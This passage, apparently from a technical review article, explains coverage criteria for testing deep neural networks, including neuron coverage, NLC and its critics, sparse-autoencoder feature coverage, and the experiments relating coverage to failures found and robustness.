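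3. Discard the result if it differs too much from the original.
4. Run the network on it, and report the input if the output breaks a rule that the tester has set.
5. If the input has reached something new under the coverage criterion, add it to the pool. Return to step 1.

Step 5 makes this loop different from purely random testing. An altered input that increases coverage becomes a starting point for further alterations, even if the network handled it correctly, so small changes can accumulate over many rounds. Unlike DeepXplore, the loop doesn't need gradients, and for most criteria it needs only the neurons' outputs.

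DeepHunter uses the *DeepGauge* criteria. TensorFuzz treats an input as new, and adds it to the pool, if the list of neuron outputs it produces is far enough from every list already recorded. Suppose two neurons have produced only (0, 0) and the tester sets a minimum distance of 4. An input that produces (3, 4) is 5 away from (0, 0), so it is added. A later input that produces (3, 5) is only 1 away from (3, 4), so it is not.

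According to Huang and colleagues, researchers used TensorFuzz to find numerical errors and disagreements between networks and their quantised versions, which store numbers less precisely to save memory. Comparing a network with its quantised version is a form of differential testing that doesn't require training a second model.

The choice of criterion strongly affects how the pool grows. Yuan and colleagues ran a loop like this on their CIFAR-10 ResNet for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours, trying as many as 50 alterations per round. The loop accepted 1,817 inputs under plain neuron coverage, 10 under boundary coverage, and none under k-multisection coverage, so the last two criteria gave it almost nothing new to build on. Under their own measure, NLC, it accepted an input in all 10,000 rounds.

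### The dispute over NLC

NLC (neural coverage) measures how widely a layer's outputs vary instead of counting neurons or sections. Yuan and colleagues argue that the neurons in a layer work together and have continuous outputs, so sorting each neuron separately into "on" or "off", or into sections, discards information.

They list eight requirements for a good criterion. It should:

- describe the continuous outputs of neurons precisely
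- capture correlations between neurons
- reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed
- respond to how densely those outputs cluster
- be able to use knowledge from the training data
- run as matrix operations, which modern hardware does quickly
- update cheaply when a new test arrives
- need no settings from the user.

The paper that introduced NLC compares it with twelve earlier criteria and concludes that only NLC meets all eight of the paper's own requirements. This is unsurprising, because NLC was designed to meet them.

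NLC uses two standard statistics. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. Suppose four tests give neuron A outputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and neuron B outputs of 2, −2, 2 and −2. The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 2. The formula counts the covariance twice, once in each order, so the layer scores (1 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

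Three years after NLC appeared at ICSE, a software engineering conference, Kim and colleagues presented their reply there. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage. The group argues that NLC lacks three properties that any coverage criterion needs.

Coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, since a new test can't undo what earlier tests reached. A score based on variance can break this rule. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the score drops by more than a third even though the suite still includes both original tests.

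Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so they update the score only when it rises. In the example, the program ignores +5 and −5 and the score stays at 100. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, they raise the score from 0 to 25. The program then accepts +10 and −10 too, and the same four tests end with a score of 62.5 instead of 100.

To measure the effect on real data, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent of the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46 to 10.42 per cent on ImageNet. These are the extremes of 20 runs, and their standard errors for CIFAR-10 imply that a typical run differed from the average by only about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. An error of this size hardly matters for comparing very different test suites, but a developer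 who changes a few tests and sees the score drop by 5 per cent can't tell whether the tests got worse or merely ran in a different order.

The remaining objection is that NLC has no upper bound, so a developer can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues accept the lack of a bound and advise developers to push the score as high as they can. They point out that a percentage can also mislead, since the CIFAR-10 training images alone take plain neuron coverage to 100 per cent on their ResNet at a threshold of 0.2.

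Because NLC has no fixed scale, differences in scale between layers can also dominate the total. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and constants feeding one layer by 10 makes that layer's NLC 100 times as high, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 keeps the network's predictions exactly the same. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every network they examined, and they recommend reporting a separate score for each layer.

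They also propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that a layer's outputs fill. Their example compares two layers of three neurons, where each neuron has a variance of 4. In the first layer, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with both neuron 1 and neuron 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 are related, with a covariance of 2. NLC is 16/9 (about 1.78) for both layers, but the determinant is 56 for the first and 48 for the second.

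The difference is starker for neurons A and B above. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. B's output was always twice A's, so the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2² = 0. If B had instead produced 2, 2, −2 and −2, the covariance would be 0 and the determinant would rise to 4, but NLC would fall from 2.25 to 1.25. The determinant seems to rank these two cases correctly, because tests that vary two neurons separately explore more than tests in which one neuron's output is always a fixed multiple of the other's.

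But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and wouldn't fix the faults they found in NLC. For a single neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it falls from 100 to 62.5 in their example. It is also zero whenever the number of tests is no greater than the number of neurons in the layer, or if any neuron gives the same output on every test. A layer of 1,000 neurons would need at least 1,001 tests to score above zero.

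The two teams also disagree about the experiments. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score 10,000 real test images above any number of noisy copies of 100 of them, and 100,000 copies above 10,000. Their results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet show how much each test set added to what the training data had already covered:

| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
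|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| Top-k coverage, k = 10 | 0.38% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 44 buckets | 69 buckets | 83 buckets |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gives the expected order. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how it is measured, and that noisy copies may effectively be new inputs for the network. They compared the average distribution of activation values in different test sets. The distribution for noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images diverged from that of the full test set by only about 0.00006, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 similar images.

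But this comparison is a poor guide to rare inputs, because they barely affect an average. If a situation appears in one image in 1,000, a random selection of 100 images has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and adding noise will not produce it if it is missing. The full 10,000 images almost certainly contain it. Yuan and colleagues' assumption is therefore more sensible for finding rare failures, and it is a real weakness of the older criteria that noise raised their scores so easily.

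Kim and colleagues are more persuasive about a second assumption, that test sets which expose more errors should have higher coverage. They note that in ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a full suite that exposes none. Their experiment is weaker. Yuan and colleagues had expected 10,000 ordinary images to score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes too small to alter the network's predictions. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of image on 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary images detected 44 of the networks and the altered ones detected 46. The difference is very small, and Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set instead of a tenth of it.

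Kim and colleagues do accept that NLC could help guide automatic test generation, and they call Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment properly designed. It seems fair to accept NLC as a guide for search but not as a coverage criterion in the usual sense, because it lists no parts or states to reach, but a search can use a score whose maximum is unknown.

### Learned features in language models

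Recent work on language models has returned to counting, but it counts learned features instead of neurons. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of such autoencoders from the Qwen language model team, has dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. Many features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that responds to questions about robbery and burglary, and another that responds to the word "According".

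*Qwen-Scope* uses feature coverage to measure redundancy in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. It records which features are active at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each question. Let F be the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and let cₙ be the share of them that n randomly chosen questions activate on average. For a benchmark of N questions,

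redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

Suppose three questions activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. One question activates two-thirds of the three features, two questions activate eight-ninths of them on average, and all three questions activate every feature, so redundancy is about 0.85. If the questions had activated {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, redundancy would be only 0.33.

*Qwen-Scope* compares this score with a measure that takes more computation: the smallest number of questions that ranks 26 models in the same order as the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85. The paper also measures overlap between benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 per cent of the features that the school-level problems in GSM8K activate, while GSM8K activates only 10 per cent of MATH's. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing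 MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss.

That conclusion applies to ranking models, which is a different task from finding failures. *Qwen-Scope* gives an example of two near-identical questions, one asking what percentage of some spools of thread are blue and the other what percentage of some socks are red. Only one is needed to rank models, but a tester looking for unusual failures might want both, since a model that got only one right would reveal that it is sensitive to wording.

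Li and colleagues use feature coverage to choose diverse training data. They take a large reference collection for a task and use a language model to pick out the features relevant to that task. Their measure, feature activation coverage, is

FAC = relevant features active in the new data / relevant features active in the reference collection

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the new data activate 150 of them, FAC is 0.75 and 50 features are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate examples from its description. The researchers select one candidate that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, show both to the language model as a guide for writing new examples, and keep those that activate the feature strongly enough.

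A model trained on 2,000 examples made this way followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from MAGPIE, an earlier method. In a separate task, detecting toxic text, the correlation between FAC and performance was 0.95. Covering more of the missing features helped more than writing extra examples for features already covered, which suggests that the gains came from variety more than from quantity.

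Li and colleagues warn that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which can depend on several layers. The reference collection also limits how well this kind of coverage can find rare failures. A feature counts as missing only if something in the collection activates it, so the method may not detect that a situation is missing if it never occurs there.

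## Why a fully covered network can still fail

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that plain neuron coverage requires each hidden neuron (one between the input and output layers) to be activated by at least one test. Correctness requires much more, because the output must be right on every valid input, meaning every input that belongs to the task and has a correct answer that people can recognise. A network can therefore reach 100 per cent neuron coverage and still fail, and an example with two neurons is enough to show how.

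### A failure that two tests miss

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

The network outputs h1 + h2, which is wrong only when it exceeds 0.9. For example, the network might set brake pressure, where anything above 0.9 locks the wheels.

The test (1, 0) gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, so it activates the first neuron, and the output of 0.5 is correct. The test (0, 1) activates the second neuron and also passes, which brings coverage to 100 per cent. But on the input (1, 1), both neurons produce 0.5, so the sum is 1 and the network fails.

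Raising the threshold doesn't help. Each test drives its neuron to its maximum of 0.5, so the same two tests give full coverage at any threshold below 0.5. Dividing each neuron's range into five sections, as in k-multisection coverage, doesn't help either. The tests (0.55, 0.95), (0.65, 0.85), (0.75, 0.75), (0.85, 0.65) and (0.95, 0.55) reach every section of both neurons' ranges, and the output is a harmless 0.5 each time.

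Random testing would find the failure eventually. The sum exceeds 0.9 only when x1 + x2 is more than 1.9, which is a small triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of landing there is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, the number of tests n must satisfy

1 − 0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

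or 598 tests. A developer who stopped at full coverage would have stopped after two.

### When coverage leads to the failure

If we now add a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9), and leave the output as it was, the new neuron is active exactly when the output is wrong. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't activate it, so coverage is 67 per cent, and any test that raises coverage to 100 per cent will expose the failure.

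The tester still has to find such a test. At (1, 0), the sum inside h3 is −0.9, which ReLU turns into zero. A small change to x2 leaves the neuron's output at zero, so the gradient of that output is also zero. DeepXplore's coverage term relies on this gradient, so it would not guide the search here.

A search can avoid this problem by using the sum before ReLU. Huang's slides, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method that ranks inactive neurons by how close they are to activating, so a sum of −1 comes ahead of a sum of −100. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the sum positive. Starting from (1, 0), the solver would raise x2 to just above 0.9, where the network fails.

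A target helps more when a larger share of the inputs that reach it cause failures. The table compares several targets in this network. The last column gives the number of random tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, if the tests are drawn only from inputs that reach the target.

| Target | Share of all inputs that reach it | Share of those that fail | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
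| No target | 100% | 0.5% | 598 |
| h1 active | 50% | 1% | 299 |
| h1 and h2 both active | 25% | 2% | 149 |
| h1 in the top fifth of its range | 10% | 5% | 59 |
| h1 and h2 both in the top fifth | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| h3 active | 0.5% | 100% | 1 |

Activating h1 only doubles the chance of a failure, from one in 200 to one in 100, and a coverage tool requires only one test that does so. Coverage therefore helps when failures make up a large share of the inputs that reach some target and the tester has a practical way to reach it.

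Whether a real network has a neuron like h3 may depend on what caused its failure. If the network learned a bad rule, say from a batch of mislabelled images, some neuron might respond mainly to inputs the rule applies to, and activating it would expose the fault. But many rare failures probably occur because the training data had too few examples of a situation for the network to learn anything about it. The network may then have no neuron devoted to that situation, so measuring coverage would not give testers a neuron to target.

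### The red nose

Pei and colleagues illustrated the need for neuron coverage with an example structured like the two-neuron network. A simplified network sorts pictures into cars and faces, and its neurons have labels for what they detect, such as "Nose" and "Red". Suppose it mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because few pictures contain a red nose.

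Pei and colleagues are right that ordinary testing could miss the clown, but full neuron coverage could miss it too. A picture of an ordinary face activates "Nose" and one of a red car activates "Red", so two common pictures cover both neurons. Pei and colleagues attribute the failure to an "unlikely combination of neurons", but their measure counts each neuron separately.

DeepXplore might still produce the combination by luck. If "Nose" is on its list of inactive neurons when it starts from the red car, the search will favor changes that make something red look more like a nose, if the permitted changes allow it. Once "Nose" is off the list, the coverage term no longer favors those changes, and the search would depend on the models disagreeing.

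### Few tests, many patterns

If m neurons can be activated, a tester needs at most m tests to cover them all, one per neuron, and a single test often activates several. But each neuron can be on or off for a given input, so there can be up to 2^m on-off patterns. With two neurons there can be four patterns, and two tests that produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover both neurons but exercise only two of those patterns.

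The actual number of patterns can be much lower when the input has few dimensions. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line, and m lines create at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Ten neurons therefore give at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024. Adding h3 to the example gives five patterns instead of eight, because h3 can be on only when h1 and h2 are both on.

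Images limit the number of possible activation patterns much less, because an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The largest fully connected MNIST network in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) has 378 hidden neurons. If all of them can be activated, 378 tests are enough for full neuron coverage, but there could be up to 2^378, or about 6 × 10^113, patterns of active and inactive neurons.

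In practice, far fewer tests can be enough to reach almost full coverage. Sun and colleagues trained ten such networks, each at least 97 per cent accurate, and picked 25 test images at random for each one. To raise coverage, they changed every zero-valued pixel to a random value between 0 and 0.1, which adds faint speckles to the black background. The images reached almost 100 per cent coverage in all ten networks but revealed no adversarial examples.

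*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) describes the inputs behind this result as 25 random inputs, but leaves out the speckles. Sun and colleagues give no coverage figure for the unaltered images. It is also unsurprising that so few images revealed so little, because a network that misreads three digits in every hundred will get 25 in a row right about 47 per cent of the time.

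Sun and colleagues found adversarial examples in all ten networks when they searched with their own criteria, which use pairs of neurons, although they set no tight limit on how far an image could change. Random sampling also did poorly, as 100,000 random variations of one image exposed an adversarial example in only one of the ten networks. The weakness of neuron coverage therefore does not by itself justify random testing.

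Sekhon and Fleming got an even more extreme result with DeepXplore's own code and a threshold of zero. On LeNet-1, the smallest of the DeepXplore digit networks, two generated images reached full coverage, because most inputs activate nearly every neuron. Sekhon and Fleming then found many more inputs on which the networks disagreed. Neuron coverage never requires a test in which a neuron is off, which is the unusual case in such a network.

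### What finer criteria buy

A natural response is to count combinations of neurons. Sekhon and Fleming propose a criterion based on triplets, each with two neurons in one layer and one in the next. It requires tests of the different on-off combinations within each triplet. After 550 generated tests, average neuron coverage across three digit-recognition networks was 98.5 per cent, but coverage under their criterion was only 31 per cent.

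The number of targets grows quickly when a criterion counts combinations of neurons. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons by DeepXplore's count, but 651,720 triplets. The network with 378 hidden neurons has 23,602 pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and Sun and colleagues generated 20,459 pairs of tests to cover 86.7 per cent of them.

Researchers disagree about how large the combinations of neurons need to be. Sekhon and Fleming cite evidence from combinatorial testing, which tests combinations of a program's settings, that nearly all failures involve relatively few settings. Marijan and Gotlieb object to an earlier method that handled only two-way combinations, arguing that real systems typically have much higher levels of interaction. The evidence from ordinary programs may not apply to neural networks, because a neuron usually adds up the outputs of many others, and any number of them could contribute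 to a failure.

Even covering every pattern wouldn't be enough, because one input can pass while another with the same pattern fails. In the two-neuron network, the tests (0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) cover all four patterns, and all pass. The input (0.6, 0.6) turns both neurons on, just as (1, 1) does, but its output is only 0.2.

A test suite that satisfies a stronger coverage criterion can still miss failures that a smaller suite finds. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) defines one criterion as weaker than another if every test suite that fully satisfies the second also fully satisfies the first. By this definition neuron coverage is weaker than pattern coverage. Yet the single test (1, 1) gives full neuron coverage and exposes the failure, while the four tests above give full pattern coverage and miss it.

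One test can't show that a network behaves correctly on every input that produces the same activation pattern. Within a pattern, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. With both neurons on, the output in the example is x1 + x2 − 1, which is largest at (1, 1), so one short calculation finds the failure. Huang notes that checking every pattern amounts to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds, but that there can be more than 2^10,000 patterns. Such a proof also needs an exact definition of failure, such as an output above 0.9, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a picture of a clown.

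Developers can extend a test result to nearby inputs if they know how fast the output can change. In the example, moving each input by up to d changes the output by at most 2d. The output at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.2, so it cannot exceed 0.9 while both inputs stay within 0.35 of 0.6. Sun, Huang and Kroening describe a method based on this principle, which divides the input space into boxes small enough for one test to verify a whole box. But even splitting each MNIST pixel's range in half produces 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

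### Neurons and program statements

The comparison with ordinary code is closer than it may look. Huang writes a neural network out as a program in which each ReLU neuron contains a line like this:

if (sum > 0) output = sum

At a threshold of zero, a neuron counts as covered when the assignment runs. If a program had a separate copy of this line for every neuron, its statement coverage would be the same as neuron coverage.

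A program statement can also fail after a test has covered it, because other inputs may reach it. For example, a test can run the line "average = total / count" with a count of 3 and pass, but the program will still crash when the count is 0.

Unlike a neuron, a program statement is something a programmer wrote for a reason. A tester who finds the 0xdeadbeef branch untested can often tell from the code what the program should do there. The programmer also meant to treat all inputs that take a branch the same way, so testing one gives some reason to expect the others to work.

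Whether a neuron activates depends on a weighted sum learned in training. The inputs that activate it may share no feature that a person could name, and Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property. Testers who find an uncovered neuron therefore know that something is untested, but often not what it is or what the correct output would be.

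### A guarantee and a guide

Defenders of coverage can accept all of this. No practical test criterion guarantees the absence of failures, and engineers use such criteria anyway. Sun and colleagues note that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires MC/DC, a criterion that calls for testing each condition's independent effect. They call it "arguable" how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, but say that high coverage can increase users' confidence.

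Proof cannot readily replace testing for large networks. According to Huang and colleagues, verification methods either work only on small networks or give approximate answers. Testing works on networks of realistic size but does not provide proof. Its results can then support an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

On this view, coverage is meant to show what is untested. If no test has activated h3, no test has checked what the network does when h3 is active. Accuracy figures don't reveal this gap, and in the example it points directly to the failure. The two-neuron network shows that full coverage doesn't guarantee correctness, but Pei and colleagues never claimed that it does.

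This is a good reply, but it defends coverage as a guide to further testing, and coverage can guide testing only while some neurons have not been activated. Coverage was full after two tests in the example and after two images on LeNet-1. Even low coverage can mislead, because some neurons may be impossible to activate. A neuron computing ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2.5) would stay off for every permitted input, so a tester would waste time trying to activate it.

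People also want to use coverage as evidence that few failures remain. Huang and colleagues write that, intuitively, high coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes the network versions of MC/DC as more likely to enter certification procedures for safety-critical systems. A certifier needs more than a list of suggested further tests to judge whether a system is safe enough to release.

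The examples here can't settle whether coverage provides such evidence, because coverage is very useful when h3 is included and nearly useless when it is left out. The answer depends on how often the inputs that make real networks fail activate a neuron, or a manageable combination of neurons, that few other inputs activate. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues observe in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that researchers have "implicitly assumed" that raising coverage improves a test suite.

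Researchers can check whether neuron coverage and the number of failures found rise together, as several correlation studies have tried to do. The comparison has to use test suites of equal size, because adding tests can raise both numbers even if coverage contributes nothing. To find out whether coverage is a good guide for finding failures, researchers would need to run the same search with and without it, give both versions the same computing time, and compare how many distinct failures or planted faults each finds.

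## What experiments show about coverage and failures found

The size of a test suite can distort a comparison between coverage and failures. If a model fails on 1 per cent of its inputs, a hundred random tests will find about one failure and a thousand will find about ten. The larger suite will probably have higher coverage too.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied test suites for ordinary programs. When they held suite size constant, they found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the number of planted faults detected. Harel-Canada and colleagues liken their own findings on neural networks to this result.

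### Raising coverage during an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues gave every test suite 100 images, split equally among the classes. They then altered the images with two standard attacks, algorithms that use gradients to find small changes that make a model err. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the change that most misleads the model within a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit, but balances how much a change misleads the model against the size of the change.

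These attacks normally have little effect on coverage, so the researchers added a term that penalises a layer when a few neurons dominate its output:

penalty = λ × Σ D(outputs of the layer, uniform outputs)

The sum runs over the layers, D measures how far a layer's outputs are from being equal, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the goal of fooling the model. If one neuron out of four produces 70 per cent of a layer's total output and the others produce 10 per cent each, D is about 0.45. If each produces 25 per cent, D is zero. Reducing the penalty therefore spreads activity to neurons that were less active before. At a threshold of 0.2, this raised neuron coverage by an average of 17 per cent of its starting value.

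Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 test suites for eight models by varying λ, the layers and the attack settings. Four of the models classified handwritten digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predicted steering angles. The researchers counted an attack as successful, and therefore as a failure, when the model gave the wrong output for the altered image. Steering angles are continuous, so they divided them into 25 bands of two degrees each to decide whether an output was wrong.

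They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded for each combination of eight models, two attacks and four coverage thresholds, which gave 64 results. They also examined how natural the altered images looked and how evenly the models' predictions were spread over the classes. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7 in either direction.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage, out of 64 | Negative correlations of any strength, out of 64 |
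|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over output classes | 3 | 21 |

The naturalness figures come from two automatic scores that other researchers developed to judge image generators. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not score the digit images because the scores suit photographs, so the 64 results presumably come from four models and both scores.

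To measure the spread over classes, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use for species:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln(number of classes)

where pᵢ is the share of the predictions that fall in class i. With ten classes, evenness is 1 if each class gets a tenth of the predictions, about 0.30 if two classes get half each, and 0 if one class gets them all. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others to begin with. Pushing coverage up therefore pushes the altered images towards those classes.

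The row on failures makes coverage look worse than the full results do, because it counts only strong positive correlations but includes negative ones of any strength, some as small as −0.04. Counting every positive correlation gives 23 positive and 33 negative, with eight cases that gave no correlation. Only one negative correlation was strong (−0.83), and both strong positive ones came from the same digit network under the same attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues' table better fits the conclusion that coverage and attack success had no consistent relationship. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected.

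Attacks succeeded less often as λ, the weight on the coverage term, increased. The average success rate was 65 per cent when λ was 0, 53 per cent when it was 1, and 35 per cent when it was 100,000. DeepXplore showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale when its coverage term was on. A developer who wants to find as many failures as possible should therefore leave the coverage term out. These results don't show that high coverage hides failures, because a search with two goals usually does worse on each than a search with one.

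Pei and colleagues' defence of their own drop in differences also applies here. Attack success counts failing images, so a suite in which 60 images fail for one reason scores higher than a suite in which 40 images fail for 40 reasons. The evenness results are weak evidence against the idea that coverage makes failures more varied, because a model can make many different mistakes that all produce the same predicted class. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't claim it is useless.

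### Coverage, robustness and retraining

Another study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness, a model's resistance to small changes in its input. The researchers trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 models in total. One of the robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how far an input can change before the model could make a mistake.

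Neuron coverage had a Kendall rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores. Kendall's method compares the models two at a time. If we ignore ties, these figures mean that the model with the higher coverage was the less robust of the two in 58 to 65 per cent of pairs.

However, the researchers ran the same test images through every model, so the differences in coverage came from the models. A network in which most neurons respond to most images will have high coverage on almost any test set. This comparison does not show whether a fuller test suite would find more failures in a given model.

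In a second comparison, closer to what a tester does, the same researchers added adversarial examples to the test set and checked whether larger increases in coverage went with larger gains in robustness after retraining. They found no such relationship for any criterion, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 the correlation with the gain in CLEVER scores was negative. Models from the GoogLeNet family, which have unusually wide layers, often showed the opposite correlations from the other models.

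Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They retrained models on altered images generated by the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter, but the models' quality did not improve along with coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) got the same result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which repeated the work with an extra dataset of satellite images and a larger network. None of the quality measures improved steadily as the training data included more failing images that raised coverage.

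Yang and colleagues also added a comparison that isolates coverage better. DeepHunter produces some failing images that activate new neurons and others that do not. The researchers retrained models on each kind and compared them on 11 measures, such as how often attacks fooled them and how confident they were in their wrong answers. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.49. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real one, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.)

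Both kinds of image were failures from the same tool, so if activating new neurons mattered much for retraining, this experiment had a good chance of showing it. It could have missed a small benefit, so it doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally useful.

Yan and colleagues also found that PGD exposed more failures than DeepHunter. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with PGD and a faster attack (p < 0.001). These results are weak evidence about coverage, though, because a gradient attack alters an image specifically to cause a wrong answer, while DeepHunter alters images at random and uses coverage to decide which to keep. A fairer test would run DeepHunter with and without coverage-based selection.

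Yang and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on gradient attacks alone. Retraining a model on images from either a gradient attack or DeepHunter didn't repair the failures found by the other. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to DeepHunter's use of rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks can't perform. But the failures remained after retraining even when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels.

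The tools were therefore finding different weaknesses, and a developer who used only the more productive one would have missed some. Measuring coverage may not have helped, because random alterations might have found the same failures without it. Retraining also significantly lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary images, whichever tool supplied the training images.

### Errors on unaltered images

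Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, studied unaltered images that a model misclassified, because a model that resists attacks may still misread ordinary road signs. A model that errs only when attacked may also be adequate for some uses, such as sorting holiday photographs.

They also tried to count the causes of failures instead of the misclassified images. They grouped the images by visual features and by the kind of mistake the model made, and treated each group as one fault. To test the grouping, they retrained a model on 85 per cent of the images in a group and tested it on the remaining 15 per cent. One CIFAR-10 network had originally misclassified all of these images. After retraining, it classified an average of 67 per cent of the held-out images correctly, but only 28 per cent of the images in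 other groups. The results for a second network were very similar. The groups aren't perfect, but the models do seem to misclassify images in the same group for related reasons.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and counted the faults in each set. They compared these counts with several coverage criteria and with the diversity of the images themselves. Their most successful measure, geometric diversity, uses a separate, ready-made network to describe each image as a list of numbers. If V is the table of these lists, with one row per image, then

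geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant, which here is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images described by (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common and score 1. If the second image is (0.9, 0.1), it is almost a copy of the first, and the score falls to 0.01.

A tester can compute this measure without running the model under test or having access to its weights, so they could use it to choose images for another company's system.

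In four of the five models, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every test set size. Plain neuron coverage correlated with faults to a statistically significant degree in only 2 of the 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The finer coverage criteria did little better overall. Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that coverage and faults are not correlated.

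Sixteen of the 20 correlations for neuron coverage were positive, with an average of about 0.09. With 60 sets per comparison, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak link. A link that weak would hardly help a tester, though, especially since geometric diversity averaged 0.31 on the same sets.

Even the correlation of 0.31 is modest. Its square is about 0.1, so diversity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how the sets ranked by number of faults. Counting groups can also miss rare failures. A group needs several similar mistakes, so an image that fails in a way no other image does may not count as a fault.

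### Choosing inputs by the model's uncertainty

Testers often have plenty of inputs but can label only a few. They can choose the inputs that add the most coverage or, more simply, those for which the model's predictions are least certain.

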